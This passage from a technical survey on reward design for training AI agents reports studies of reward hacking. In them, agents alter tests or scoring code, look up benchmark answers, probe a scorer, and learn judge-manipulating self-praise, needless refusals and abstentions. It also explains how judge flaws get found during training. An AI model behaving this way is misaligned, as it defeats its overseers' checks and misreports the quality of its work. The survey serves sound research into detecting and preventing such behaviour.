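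Tasks that no agent ever solves are a good place to look for such errors. Terminal-Bench (2026), a set of command-line tasks for agents, changed 28 of its tasks in May. In one of them, the instructions asked for a PostgreSQL query but the tests expected Spark SQL, a different dialect. Since the changes, every task has been solvable by at least one agent. Zhu and colleagues also recommend looking for agents that succeed only on the hard tasks, because they may have found a shortcut.

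In group-relative training, a wrong answer key often only wastes computing, because the agent learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. The key does harm when one attempt gives the same wrong answer. That attempt then gets the large advantage of a lone success, and any right answers in the group count as failures.

Experiments suggest that wrong answer keys reduce accuracy. Gupta and Joshi describe one that replaced correct keys with wrong answers from the model being trained. Accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Correcting the keys was the only remedy in that study that worked. Random errors seem to do less harm. In another experiment, flipping the rewards on 40% of questions reduced a model's final score from 75.9% to 72.0%. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different set-ups.

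### Satisfying the rule with a worse answer

Even a rule that works perfectly may cover only part of what the user wants. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, studied instructions that combine a request with a constraint that code can check. One constraint was to include exactly five numbers. Given the request alone, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote an explanation that LLM judges scored 9.33 out of 10. With the constraint added, it returned only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,", which received full credit under the rule but 2.00 from the judges.

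Yoon and colleagues then trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, in five configurations, using the rule's verdict as the reward. The average score for satisfying constraints rose from 27.0 to 44.9 out of 100, while the quality of the answers fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. Quality fell most on constraints about individual words, which were hardest for the models to satisfy. On those constraints, the models learned to write much shorter answers.

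The paper explains the problem with Bayes' rule. For a request x, a constraint c and a response y,

log p(y | x, c) = log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x) − log p(c | x)

The last term is the same for every response, so it doesn't affect which one is best. The rule checks the first term on the right, which measures whether the response meets the constraint, but leaves out the second, which measures how likely the response would be if the user had made the request without the constraint.

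Their correction, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), adds a version of the missing term. It uses a frozen copy of the model from before training. For each task, the copy writes one answer with the constraint and one without it. It then calculates the average log-probability per token of each answer as a reply to the request alone. These two values, ℓ₀ and ℓ₁, are normally the lower and upper ends of a target range. If v is the rule's reward and ℓ is the same measure for a new response, the reward is:

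| Likelihood of the response | Reward | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ below ℓ₀ | v | Gives no bonus to an answer that may be worse than before training |
| ℓ from ℓ₀ to ℓ₁ | v + 0.1, if v is above 0 | Favours responses that also answer the request |
| ℓ above ℓ₁ | 0 | Discourages text that is merely predictable |

The upper limit is necessary because repetitive text is very predictable. When Yoon and colleagues rewarded likelihood without an upper limit in the smallest model, its average response grew from 485 tokens to 1,677, much of it repetition, and its quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

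With CALIF, average quality stayed at 4.59 and the constraint score rose to 34.6. The increase was less than half that from the rule alone, but some of the rule's larger gain came from useless answers. On three other instruction-following benchmarks, CALIF beat the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while training with the rule alone beat them in only 14.

Yoon and colleagues also compared CALIF with a reward that uses an LLM judge. This reward added the same bonus of 0.1 when a response satisfied at least one constraint and scored above the judge's average. They tried both the original model and a stronger 30-billion-parameter model as the judge.

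| Model trained | Reward | Constraints (0–100) | Quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | CALIF | 29.8 | 5.23 |
| | Judge: the original model | 28.1 | 4.64 |
| | Judge: the stronger model | 26.9 | 5.43 |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | CALIF | 43.3 | 4.95 |
| | Judge: the original model | 39.3 | 5.23 |
| | Judge: the stronger model | 41.0 | 5.32 |

CALIF satisfied more constraints, and the stronger judge produced better-rated answers. CALIF came first on 10 of the 11 measures for Tülu and 7 for Qwen. The quality scores probably overstate the benefit of the judge rewards, because those rewards used the same scoring prompt as the final evaluation. However, the judge contributed only a small bonus of 0.1, so the experiment doesn't show how well a judge would work as the main reward.

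CALIF avoids running a judge, but it isn't purely rule-based, because a model's probabilities affect the reward. The study also relied on LLM judges to discover that quality had fallen while the rule's scores only improved.

### Answers within the agent's reach

An agent that can run code or search the internet may find the answer key or scoring code that a rule relies on. NIST, the US standards institute, describes several cases from evaluations of released models. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, saw models alter tests or scoring code and gain access to reference answers. Scale AI found models looking up benchmark answers online, and their performance fell by about 15% when it blocked Hugging Face, a website that hosts many of the benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, users found that agents had obtained information from later versions of the software they were meant to fix.

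NIST counts these as cheating if they violate the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model understood that intent. The same test makes sense for training because the agent gets the same reward either way.

Exposure of this kind can make a score meaningless. Zhu and colleagues found that agents could change the test files in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, and so score 100% without completing a single job. In KernelBench, an agent's program could read correct answers that had been left in memory.

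Not every agent exploits these weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi report that 13 leading models exploited the scoring scripts in one set of tool-use tasks at rates from 0% to 22.3%. Protecting such scripts better cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing success on the tasks. Models also differ in whether they learn to cheat during training. One small model that could overwrite its evaluator ended up cheating in 99.9% of attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems. In another study, only two of eight models learned to cheat without first seeing examples of cheating.

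An agent may also look for information about how it is scored. In August 2026, METR reported that OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked rather than to steal answer keys.

An answer can also be exposed in the data the agent is supposed to learn from. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents tables of artificial data and asked them to build models that predict one column from the others. Fixed code scored the predictions on a public test set, and the agents could repeatedly try to improve their scores. Each task contained a planted shortcut that raised the public score but was useless on a second, hidden test set.

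| Task | Planted shortcut | Runs judged to be reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Shared sources | Training and test rows come from the same users or devices, so the agent can look up part of the answer | 82.5% |
| Near-duplicates | The training data contains near-copies of the test rows, with the same answers | 72.5% |
| No signal | The labels are coin flips, so the only way to beat 50% reliably is to fit the public labels | 16.3% |

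In the first two tasks, the agent could also make an honest prediction from a real pattern in the data. Overall, two LLM judges, checked against human labels, classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. The rates for individual agents ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi's rate was low partly because it recorded no experiments in more than half its runs.

In the two tasks with numerical answers, the median hacked run had an error 1.005 higher on the hidden test set than on the public one. For the other runs, the difference was 0.012. The public score, which the code calculated correctly, was therefore a poor guide to how well the hacked runs' models would predict new data. The judges saw the hidden scores before they classified the runs, so these differences don't independently confirm their labels.

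Some of this may not have been cheating. In half the runs, the prompt asked only for a better public score, and a data analyst given that instruction might well use a column that identifies the user. In the other half, the prompt warned against leakage, duplicates and similar shortcuts, but the rate was still 54.0%, compared with 60.2% without the warning. GPT-5.4's rate fell the most, from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 51.1% to 59.4%. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment made no measurable difference.

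### The same verdict every time

A deterministic reward always gives the same verdict on the same response, but that verdict can be wrong. Determinism can even make a wrong verdict more harmful, because an agent learns a reliable trick more easily than an unreliable one. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled experiment by Egashira and colleagues, who deliberately added faults to a rule that marked arithmetic problems. When the rule rewarded any response that contained the word "python", the model's true success rate fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct rule. When a fault worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it.

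The agent also has to be able to reproduce the error. In another study, weak tests for short Python programs raised the training reward by 8.4 points, but the model's accuracy on separate tests hardly changed. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a rule is wrong than on whether the agent can find the error and repeat it. The evidence comes mainly from maths, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of evaluators for agents that work over many steps, so applying their conclusion to the outage example is an extrapolation.

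Repeatability helps builders find errors, because a fault that appears once will appear again. In the study of Python programs, the researchers examined 16 attempts at each task before training and could predict where weak tests would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of those false rewards.

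## How a language-model judge becomes a reward, and how training exploits its errors

Fixed code can't decide whether a freely worded diagnosis means the same as "expired certificate", or whether an agent explained an outage clearly to the shop's owner. LLM judges can do both to some degree, because they handle paraphrase and can apply criteria written in ordinary language. But the judge's mistakes then affect the reward, and training can steer the agent towards outputs that the judge wrongly scores highly.

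### What a judge receives and what it returns

A judge's prompt contains the task and either the agent's final answer or the full record of its actions. The record matters when the reward is meant to cover the agent's conduct, as with the unopened document in Flynt's case study. Builders may also add a target answer or a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, and this choice determines what the judge has to decide.

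| Judge | Added to its prompt | What it decides in the outage example |
|---|---|---|
| With a target answer | "Expired certificate" | Whether the submitted cause means the same thing |
| Without a target answer | Nothing | Whether the submitted cause looks right |
| With a rubric | A list of criteria | Whether, for example, the agent ruled out a network fault before submitting |

The types can overlap, and SREGym's judge has both a target answer and a rubric.

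The trainer then has to turn the judge's text into a number. The simplest way is to ask for a one-word verdict and count "correct" as 1 and anything else as 0. A finer measure uses the probabilities that the judge assigns to the words "Yes" and "No" before it writes either. Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, compute

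reward = σ((log p(Yes) − log p(No)) / τ)

and replace values below a chosen threshold with 0. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and a larger τ pulls the result towards 0.5. If the judge gives "Yes" a probability of 0.8 and "No" 0.2, the reward is 0.80 when τ is 1 and 0.67 when τ is 2.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, asked the judge for a score from 0 to 9 and averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. A judge that puts 60% on a score of 7 and 40% on 8 gives 7.4. They also tried judges that compare two outputs at a time. An output's reward is then the share of the others in its group that it beats. A group of eight needs 28 comparisons instead of eight scores, and training took about six times as long.

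Fine-grained scores can reward wrong answers in group-relative training. Suppose four attempts all name a wrong cause, and a judge without a target answer scores them 0.60, 0.61, 0.62 and 0.63. The advantage formula magnifies these small differences into advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, so the agent learns to make wrong diagnoses slightly more plausible. If the judge had rejected all four, their scores would have been equal and the agent would have learned nothing from them.

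*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) trains agents to predict the results of their actions. The reward is based on how close each prediction is to the actual result, as measured by an embedding model, which turns text into vectors. The paper reports that this reward was harder to exploit than an LLM judge, and that two-valued rewards were harder to exploit than graded ones.

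### Judge rewards that improved a model

Judge rewards can work well. Shen and colleagues used a judge reward on maths problems that had no stored answer, and answer matching on problems that did. This combination scored 5 to 10 points higher on maths tests than answer matching alone for models with under a billion parameters, and about 1.5 points higher for a model with 6.7 billion. Part of the gain may come from the extra problems rather than from the judge. But with a strong judge, the judge reward alone did about as well as answer matching.

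Rubric judges have produced gains too. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions with a rubric judge. Its score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, rose from 42.8 to 47.4, while its score on a writing benchmark fell from 4.5 to 4.1. This was the study's comparison run, and it shows the results the same judge can produce when training doesn't exploit a serious flaw in it.

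### Random and systematic error

Wang and colleagues describe a judge's score as a sum of three parts:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise is random error. It makes some good attempts look bad and some bad ones look good, but over many attempts it favours neither, so it weakens the training signal without changing what the agent learns to do. Bias is systematic error, such as a consistent preference for long answers or a confident tone. It gives the agent a second way to raise its reward. If a confident tone is easier to produce than a correct diagnosis, the agent may learn the tone instead. Averaging ten scores for each attempt reduces the noise but not the bias.

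A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set is not enough to show whether it is fit for training, because the test outputs come from models that have not trained against that judge. Suppose a judge accepts any diagnosis that cites an invented log entry, and one test output in 200 contains such an entry. The judge could score 99.5% on the test. But once the agent learns to invent log entries, the judge will wrongly accept most of the agent's outputs.

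### Reasoning judges and a model that scored too well

The experiment by Liu and colleagues shows how poorly a fixed test can predict the outcome of training. They treated a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality and used its scores on about 164,000 outputs to train smaller judges. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning, a skill learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. Liu and colleagues then trained models against the judges for up to 1,200 steps and used gpt-oss-120b to score the models' responses to 1,000 new requests.

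On the fixed test, a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the standard slightly better than a 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement), but the smaller judge worked better in training. Models trained against non-reasoning judges eventually earned almost the maximum score from them, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. Larger non-reasoning judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it. Giving the 14-billion-parameter judge rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b raised its agreement to 89.7 but did not prevent the fall either. When models were trained against reasoning judges, their scores from both the training judge and gpt-oss-120b kept rising.

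Liu and colleagues read about 100 of the outputs behind this apparent success for reasoning judges. They found that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had learned to refuse harmless requests, add text that manipulates a judge and praise its own response, and that it did so consistently. They rewrote the instructions to gpt-oss-120b to target this behaviour, but it still gave these responses high marks.

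The trick also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compares answers in the public benchmark Arena-Hard. On the creative-writing part, the Llama model scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). The study's two Qwen models did not score as high.

Because the standard, gpt-oss-120b, was itself an LLM judge, a rising score could mean better answers or a more effective way of fooling it, and the only way to tell was to read the outputs. The reasoning judges may have inherited gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses by learning from examples of its reasoning, so that the same outputs fooled both. Training with judges that had learned to reason without those examples produced the familiar pattern, in which the training judge's scores rose but the standard's did not. This result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it.

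### A judge that had the target answer

A model can still exploit a judge that has been given the target answer. In *When the Judge Gets Played*, Su (2026) compared 16 training runs, covering four models and four mixtures of rewards. In one, Su trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, while GPT-4o compared its answers with the stored ones. Su also tested the model on SimpleQA, a separate set of short factual questions. Around step 400, the share of SimpleQA answers that GPT-4o marked correct jumped from about 5% to about 95%.

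The model had not learned the facts. GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA responses from the end of training, but only 6.7% contained the stored answer, down from 8.0% before training. Su doesn't explain why the sample scored so far below the 95% peak. The responses had become longer and more heavily formatted, with headings, bullet points and invented background sections.

The judge's error was systematic. When GPT-4o graded the same responses five times, it accepted between 32% and 34% each time and gave 95% to 97% of them the same verdict in all five rounds. Su also asked GPT-4o to reformat the untrained model's responses without changing their content, and the share it accepted rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. GPT-4o may have corrected a few answers while reformatting, so the effect of format alone could be smaller.

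Su argues that the exploiting model was already writing in the style the judge rewards, because reformatting lowered its HotpotQA score by 4 points. But on SimpleQA, reformatting raised its score by 10 points, about as much as it raised the other models' scores. Su later replaced the long grading prompt with a five-line one and has not observed the problem since. Only one of the original 16 runs had gone wrong, so it's hard to tell how much the new prompt helped.

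### Judges without a target answer

Leaving the target answer out of the judge's prompt removes one place it could leak from. But the judge must then decide whether an answer looks right, which is easier to exploit than a comparison with the target.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model write four answers to each school maths problem and judge them itself. Zhou then trained the model on pairs of accepted and rejected answers, using direct preference optimization instead of group-relative training. The model had to answer without reasoning first, to keep its accuracy low. After two rounds of training, it accepted 94% of its own answers, up from 72%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%.

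On a sample of 128 problems, an unchanged copy of the original judge accepted 65% of the model's wrong answers before training and 89% afterwards, so the model had not simply become a more lenient judge. When the reward instead came from exact comparison with the stored answer, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the judge's acceptance rate did not become inflated.

The expected-reward formula shows how far this can go. If q is the model's accuracy, then

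share accepted − q = (1 − q)FP − q × FN ≤ 1 − q

When the model's accuracy is about 20%, the judge can overstate it by at most 80 points, and Zhou measured an overstatement of 73.5 points. When the model could reason first, its accuracy started at 84% and the overstatement was 8.6 points. The risk of overstatement is therefore greatest on tasks that the agent usually fails.

Using more judges didn't solve the problem. Zhou had three judges from different developers score the trained model's answers and accepted an answer only if all three agreed. Together, the judges still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in the best of three runs and 65% on average. When Zhou used their joint verdict as the reward, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 73%. A larger judge not used in training also accepted more wrong answers, up from 56% to 85%.

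Making the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's cut the false-positive rate to 1.2%. Merely telling it to recompute the answer left the rate at 72%. The judge could solve 93% of these problems by itself, but it tended to accept an answer it was shown. This remedy requires a judge that can do the task and an answer that can be compared exactly. On programming tasks, it helped a judge with 8 billion parameters but slightly harmed one with 1.7 billion, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. It also means the judge has a target answer again, which could leak if the judge communicates with the agent.

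Zhou's main experiment suppressed the model's reasoning, so its setting was somewhat artificial. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, let models write full solutions to the same kind of problem and used group-relative training. In 12 combinations of model and judge, none gained more than 4 percentage points in average accuracy on new problems. These are the results for a model with half a billion parameters:

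| Judge | Answers accepted, before and after | Answers correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

This model didn't decline when it was trained with the stored answers as the reward, so the judges caused the decline. It also didn't measurably improve with the stored answers, so the judges don't explain its lack of progress. A model three times the size gained 5.4 points from training with the stored answers.

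Some wrong solutions that judges accepted were almost right. In one, every step was correct until the last, where the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

Accuracy during training can also mislead. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the model's training attempts became more accurate at first. Wang examined four of these and found that the models had mostly become more consistent in giving their usual answers. In one case, accuracy rose by 23 points when the model sampled its words at random, but by only 3.5 points, within the margin of error, when it always chose the most likely word.

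### Biases planted on purpose

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to say which one a model is exploiting and when it started. Wang and colleagues built a training environment called CHERRL to control this. One judge scores the response against a rubric, and a second checks for a single planted feature. The reward is

reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

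The four features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed layout. Wang and colleagues tried each on two datasets, one for following instructions and one for medical questions. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to collect the bonus while its rubric score stalled or fell. They suspect that in the other two runs the feature was too rare for the model to discover.

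Some biases took much longer to discover than others:

| Dataset | Feature | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instructions | Layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Medical | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means it was more common in good answers. Features with higher ratios tended to be exploited sooner, probably because training reinforced them along with the good answers. There were only six runs, but the pattern held within both datasets. If correct diagnoses in the outage example tend to be technical, a bias towards technical vocabulary would be a greater early risk than a bias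 towards self-praise.

The harm also varied. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8, and training without a planted bias raised this to 47.4. The model that learned self-praise scored only 36.1. The models that learned particular words and blessings scored 44.4 and 43.2 respectively, so training still helped them a little.

### Predicting which flaw training finds first

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) showed that even strong judges can accept trivial text that contains no answer. An agent may never produce such text, however, and then the flaw does no harm. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore combine the judge's weakness with the agent's habits in a measure called exposure:

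exposure = responses per step × share that contain the flaw × share of those that the judge accepts

Suppose an agent produces 256 responses per step. A flaw that appears in 2% of them and fools the judge 60% of the time is rewarded about 3.1 times per step on average. A flaw that appears in 0.5% of them and fools the judge 90% of the time is rewarded only about 1.2 times. The agent should therefore learn the first flaw sooner, even though the judge is more vulnerable to the second.

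Lyu and colleagues tested this on maths problems with 14 classes of flaw, such as meaningless symbols and unsupported claims of correctness. The judges had the target answers. The 1.5-billion-parameter model produced these flaws by itself only 19 times in 174,760 responses, so the researchers first trained it on examples of them at controlled rates. The model then learned to exploit the judge's errors in 12 of the 36 main runs. The flaw with the highest exposure took hold first in all 12, whereas the flaw that the judge accepted most often took hold first in only six. The flaw with the highest exposure also took hold first in six later runs with fewer planted examples.

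A judge's accuracy was a poor predictor of whether training would exploit it. Training exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three of its runs on hard problems, but exploited a related judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one. The more accurate judge was far more likely to accept some of the planted flaws.

All the exploitation happened on hard problems, probably because accepted responses get larger advantages when they are rare. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of responses to hard problems, so each accepted response received an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems they accepted 61% to 67%, and the advantage was 0.7 to 0.8.

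Runs without planted examples showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The study therefore predicts which known flaw will become most common once an agent produces several, but not how often agents will produce such flaws without planted examples. Su's model did produce them without planted examples.

### What passes from the judge to the model

All these cases involve false positives. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, show that a judge's false negatives can also lead a model to learn something its developers didn't intend. In 814 runs, they trained two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering had a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only if the evaluator would accept the answer more than half the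 time. Each run trained a model on 750 questions for 120 steps and tested it on about 750 others.

The evaluators included an answer key, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and five smaller judges that had no target answers. At the normal threshold, Qwen3.5-9B, one of the smaller judges, accepted 70% to 80% of the models' answers, many of them wrong, and the models learned to answer everything. Yue and Vance therefore raised the thresholds until the judges accepted only 50% or 35% of the untrained model's answers.

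Before training, Llama could name 187 of the 270 capitals of former states that Yue and Vance tested. After training with the strictest setting, it answered "I don't know" to 98% of them. For example, it had always given Rome as the capital of the Roman Empire, but now it declined to answer. It still named the capital of Kazakhstan, a current state. None of the test questions had appeared in training.

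The cause was a small number of wrong verdicts. The training set had 17 questions about capitals of former states. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, but the judge rejected 11 of those 12. It rejected "Rome" for the Roman Republic despite giving that answer a 0.96 probability of being right, because at this setting it accepted only answers above 0.98.

To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance copied a judge's verdicts, changed only those on the 12 correct answers and trained the models again. This table gives the share of known former-state capitals that the models then refused to name:

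| Model and strictness of the evaluator | None of the 12 rejected | Four rejected | All 12 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, accepts as many answers as the key | 5% | not given | 90% |
| Llama, accepts 35% of answers | 31% | 85% | 97% |
| Qwen, accepts 35% of answers | 15% | 41% | 76% |

In the first row, Llama answered "I don't know" to only 6% to 8% of all test questions, so its overall refusal rate barely showed that it had stopped answering most questions in a category. Accuracy didn't reveal this either. A majority vote of five judges caused the same problem, because the judges tended to vote against the same answers.

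The models could still produce the capitals. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right capital for about 95% of those it had refused. The models also refused to give answers that their judges would have accepted. Llama refused 62% to 95% of the former-state capitals that its own judge would have accepted. It had generalized from the judge's rejection of some answers to the whole category.

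Errors tied to individual answers, by contrast, did not carry over to new questions. Yue and Vance built an evaluator that used a fixed but meaningless calculation on the question and answer to decide which wrong answers to accept, and it accepted about 35% of them. After the model was trained with this evaluator, the evaluator accepted 83% to 85% of the model's wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35% to 36% of those to new questions, as chance would predict. This qualifies the earlier point that repeatable errors are the dangerous ones, because a repeatable error affects new tasks only if it follows a pattern that the model can recognise, such as a type of question or the form of an answer. A preference for long answers, for example, carried over to new questions in all eight runs that tested it.

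Random errors also did harm. Yue and Vance added enough random rejections to the answer key that the models abstained as often as they had under the strict judges. Llama then refused questions about 50% of the former-state capitals it knew, compared with 89% to 98% under the judges. On one dataset, the answer key wrongly rejected more than a third of correct answers, and four of six Qwen runs ended with the model answering "I don't know" to every question.

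An evaluator's knowledge of the right answers helped the trained models very little on new questions. Yue and Vance compared each trained model with a simple method that samples 32 answers to each question from the untrained model and abstains where they disagree most. Models trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this method on average, and those trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 points above it. Knowing the answers added about one correct answer per hundred new questions. A reward can only favour answers that the model already gives, and the evaluator isn't available when the model answers new questions.

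This suggested a reward that needs neither a judge nor an answer key. Before training, Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each training question. If at least 20 agreed, the majority answer became the target. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. Averaged over both models and three datasets, training with this reward scored 0.2 points lower than training with the answer key, which is within the margin of error. The results for Llama on one dataset compare it with the other rewards. A correct answer counts as 100 and "I don't know" as 50.

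| Source of the reward | Score on new questions | Known former-state capitals refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 80.7 | – |
| Answer key | 83.7 | 2% |
| Sonnet, without target answers | 84.2 | 0% |
| Small Qwen judge, with target answers | 85.9 | 0% |
| Same judge without them, normal threshold | 81.7 | 0% |
| Same, accepts 50% of answers | 74.3 | 88% |
| Same, accepts 35% of answers | 69.0 | 98% |
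| Majority of the model's own answers | 82.9 | 11% |

The majority reward still needs some questions with known answers, to choose how many samples must agree. On one dataset, Qwen was overconfident and often repeated the same wrong answer. The majority reward scored 3.4 points below the answer key there until Yue and Vance raised the number of samples that had to agree from 20 to 27. Better-informed judges also averaged higher scores than the majority reward, Sonnet by 2.0 points and the judge with target answers by 3.1.

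The study covers short factual answers, not agents that act over many steps. If the result extends to the outage example, a judge that tends to reject reports of certificate faults could teach the agent to stop reporting them, even when the agent has found one. Yue and Vance recommend that, before training, the builder collect answers that the untrained model gives consistently, have the judge score them and count the rejections for each type of question. If the judge rejects most answers to one type of question, the trained model will probably stop giving them.

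## How an evaluator gives the answer away during an episode

A model that has the target answer can leak it during an episode only if the agent reads something the model writes. In many environments the agent reads the model's comments on failed attempts, its replies to questions, or its lines as the customer in a conversation.

When the evaluator is a language model, the builder writes the answer into its prompt, where it can influence everything the model generates. The environment then copies the generated text into the agent's context, which is all the text the agent can see when it chooses its next action. Builders usually add an instruction to keep the answer secret. This makes disclosure less likely, but the answer can still affect the evaluator's wording because it remains in the prompt.

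### Three routes in the outage example

Suppose the shop's payment failure has five plausible causes: an expired certificate, a network fault, a full database, a faulty software release or a problem at the card company. The agent can learn the actual cause from a critique between attempts, an oracle's reply to a question, or an unprompted remark from a simulated user. Any of these can reveal the cause directly or indirectly.

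| Route | Outright statement | Hint that leaves one cause |
|---|---|---|
| Critique, after the agent submits "network fault" | "Wrong. The certificate had expired." | "Wrong. Which of the five can fail on a date that was fixed a year ago?" |
| Oracle's reply, when the agent asks when the errors began | "At midnight, when the certificate expired." | "At midnight. The network, the database, the latest release and the card company are all fine." |
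| Simulated user, before the agent asks anything | "Payments are down because we forgot to renew the certificate." | "Payments are down. Something we renew once a year came due last night." |

If the five causes are equally likely, the agent needs log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits of information, to identify the right one. Every entry in the last two columns supplies all 2.3 bits, while learning only that one guess was wrong supplies log₂(5/4), or about 0.3 bits. A filter that blocked the word "certificate" would stop the three statements but none of the hints.

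The agent asked one question and the oracle's hint contained the answers to five. This hint is the hardest to classify because each fact in it would have been a proper reply if the agent had asked for it.

### Comments between attempts

An agent that succeeds on its second attempt may have learned from the judge's comments, copied the answer out of them, or just benefited from another try. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026) measured how much retrying achieves by itself. A student model attempted a problem, and a fixed program checked the answer. After each wrong answer, a teacher model commented and the student tried again, up to ten attempts in all. Thirteen open-weight models, with 1 to 120 billion parameters, served as both students and teachers. In the retry-only condition, the student received only a request to revise its solution.

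| Problems solved within ten attempts | Retrying alone | Comments from the same model | Comments from the best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH (olympiad maths) | 43.9% | 48.6% | 60.5% |
| Codeforces (programming) | 52.8% | 57.0% | 68.7% |
| Linguini (linguistic puzzles) | 12.0% | 12.6% | 21.6% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) | 18.2% | 26.9% | 33.2% |

On Omni-MATH, the students solved about 23% of the problems at the first attempt. Retrying without a teacher raised that by 20.7 percentage points, and retrying with the best teacher raised it by 36.9, so more than half of the improvement would have happened anyway. The figures in the last column are also slightly too high, because the study picked each student's best teacher after seeing the results.

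The teachers in this comparison had no stored answer or solution, so the remaining 16.2 points of improvement on Omni-MATH can't have come from one. But a capable teacher can work out the answer and pass it on. In one dialogue about a grid puzzle, the student saw that the output was a cross made of four copies of a shape, but it flipped some copies instead of rotating them. The teacher never stated the answer grid, but it listed the correct rotation for every arm of the cross. This gave the student the rule, which is most of the puzzle, and the student solved it on its next try.

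For programming and grid puzzles, the teachers also received some output from the checking code, such as details of the first failed test or of mismatches with the hidden grid, so even a teacher that wasn't given the answer had some information derived from it.

In a second experiment, Cupiał and colleagues used four Gemma models in both roles and varied what the teachers knew. The figures below are the share of problems solved, averaged over attempt limits from one to ten.

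| Task set | Teacher given nothing extra | Teacher given the final answer | Teacher given the full solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 42.8% | 47.5% | 47.1% |
| Codeforces | 54.7% | not tested | 55.6% |
| Linguini | 15.1% | 33.1% | not tested |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 30.3% | 32.8% | not tested |

Access to the answer made a large difference only on Linguini, where the share of problems solved within ten attempts rose from 19.5% to 46.3%. The study suggests that a teacher benefits from the answer when it could not otherwise tell what the student should have written. Alternatively, the comments may have given the answer away. The teachers' instructions asked for "the most informative piece of information for me to succeed on the next try" but prohibited stating the final answer.

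To look for leaks, the researchers gave an LLM judge the solution, the student's answer and the teacher's comment, and asked whether the comment revealed confidential information that trivially helped the student. They checked one student and all the teachers on Omni-MATH and Linguini. The judge found leaks in at most 5% of comments. Teachers with no extra information leaked less often than those with the answer or the solution, and access to either mattered mostly for the smaller models.

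The risk of a leak is higher over a whole episode than in a single comment. An episode with ten attempts has nine comments, and if each had an independent 5% chance of leaking the answer, 37% of such episodes would contain a leak. With five attempts and four comments, the figure would be 19%. In the main experiment, the first five attempts produced 71% to 87% of the total improvement. Since 5% was the maximum, the actual risk was lower for most teachers, but leakage could still explain part of the gain on Linguini.

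### Two ways an oracle says too much

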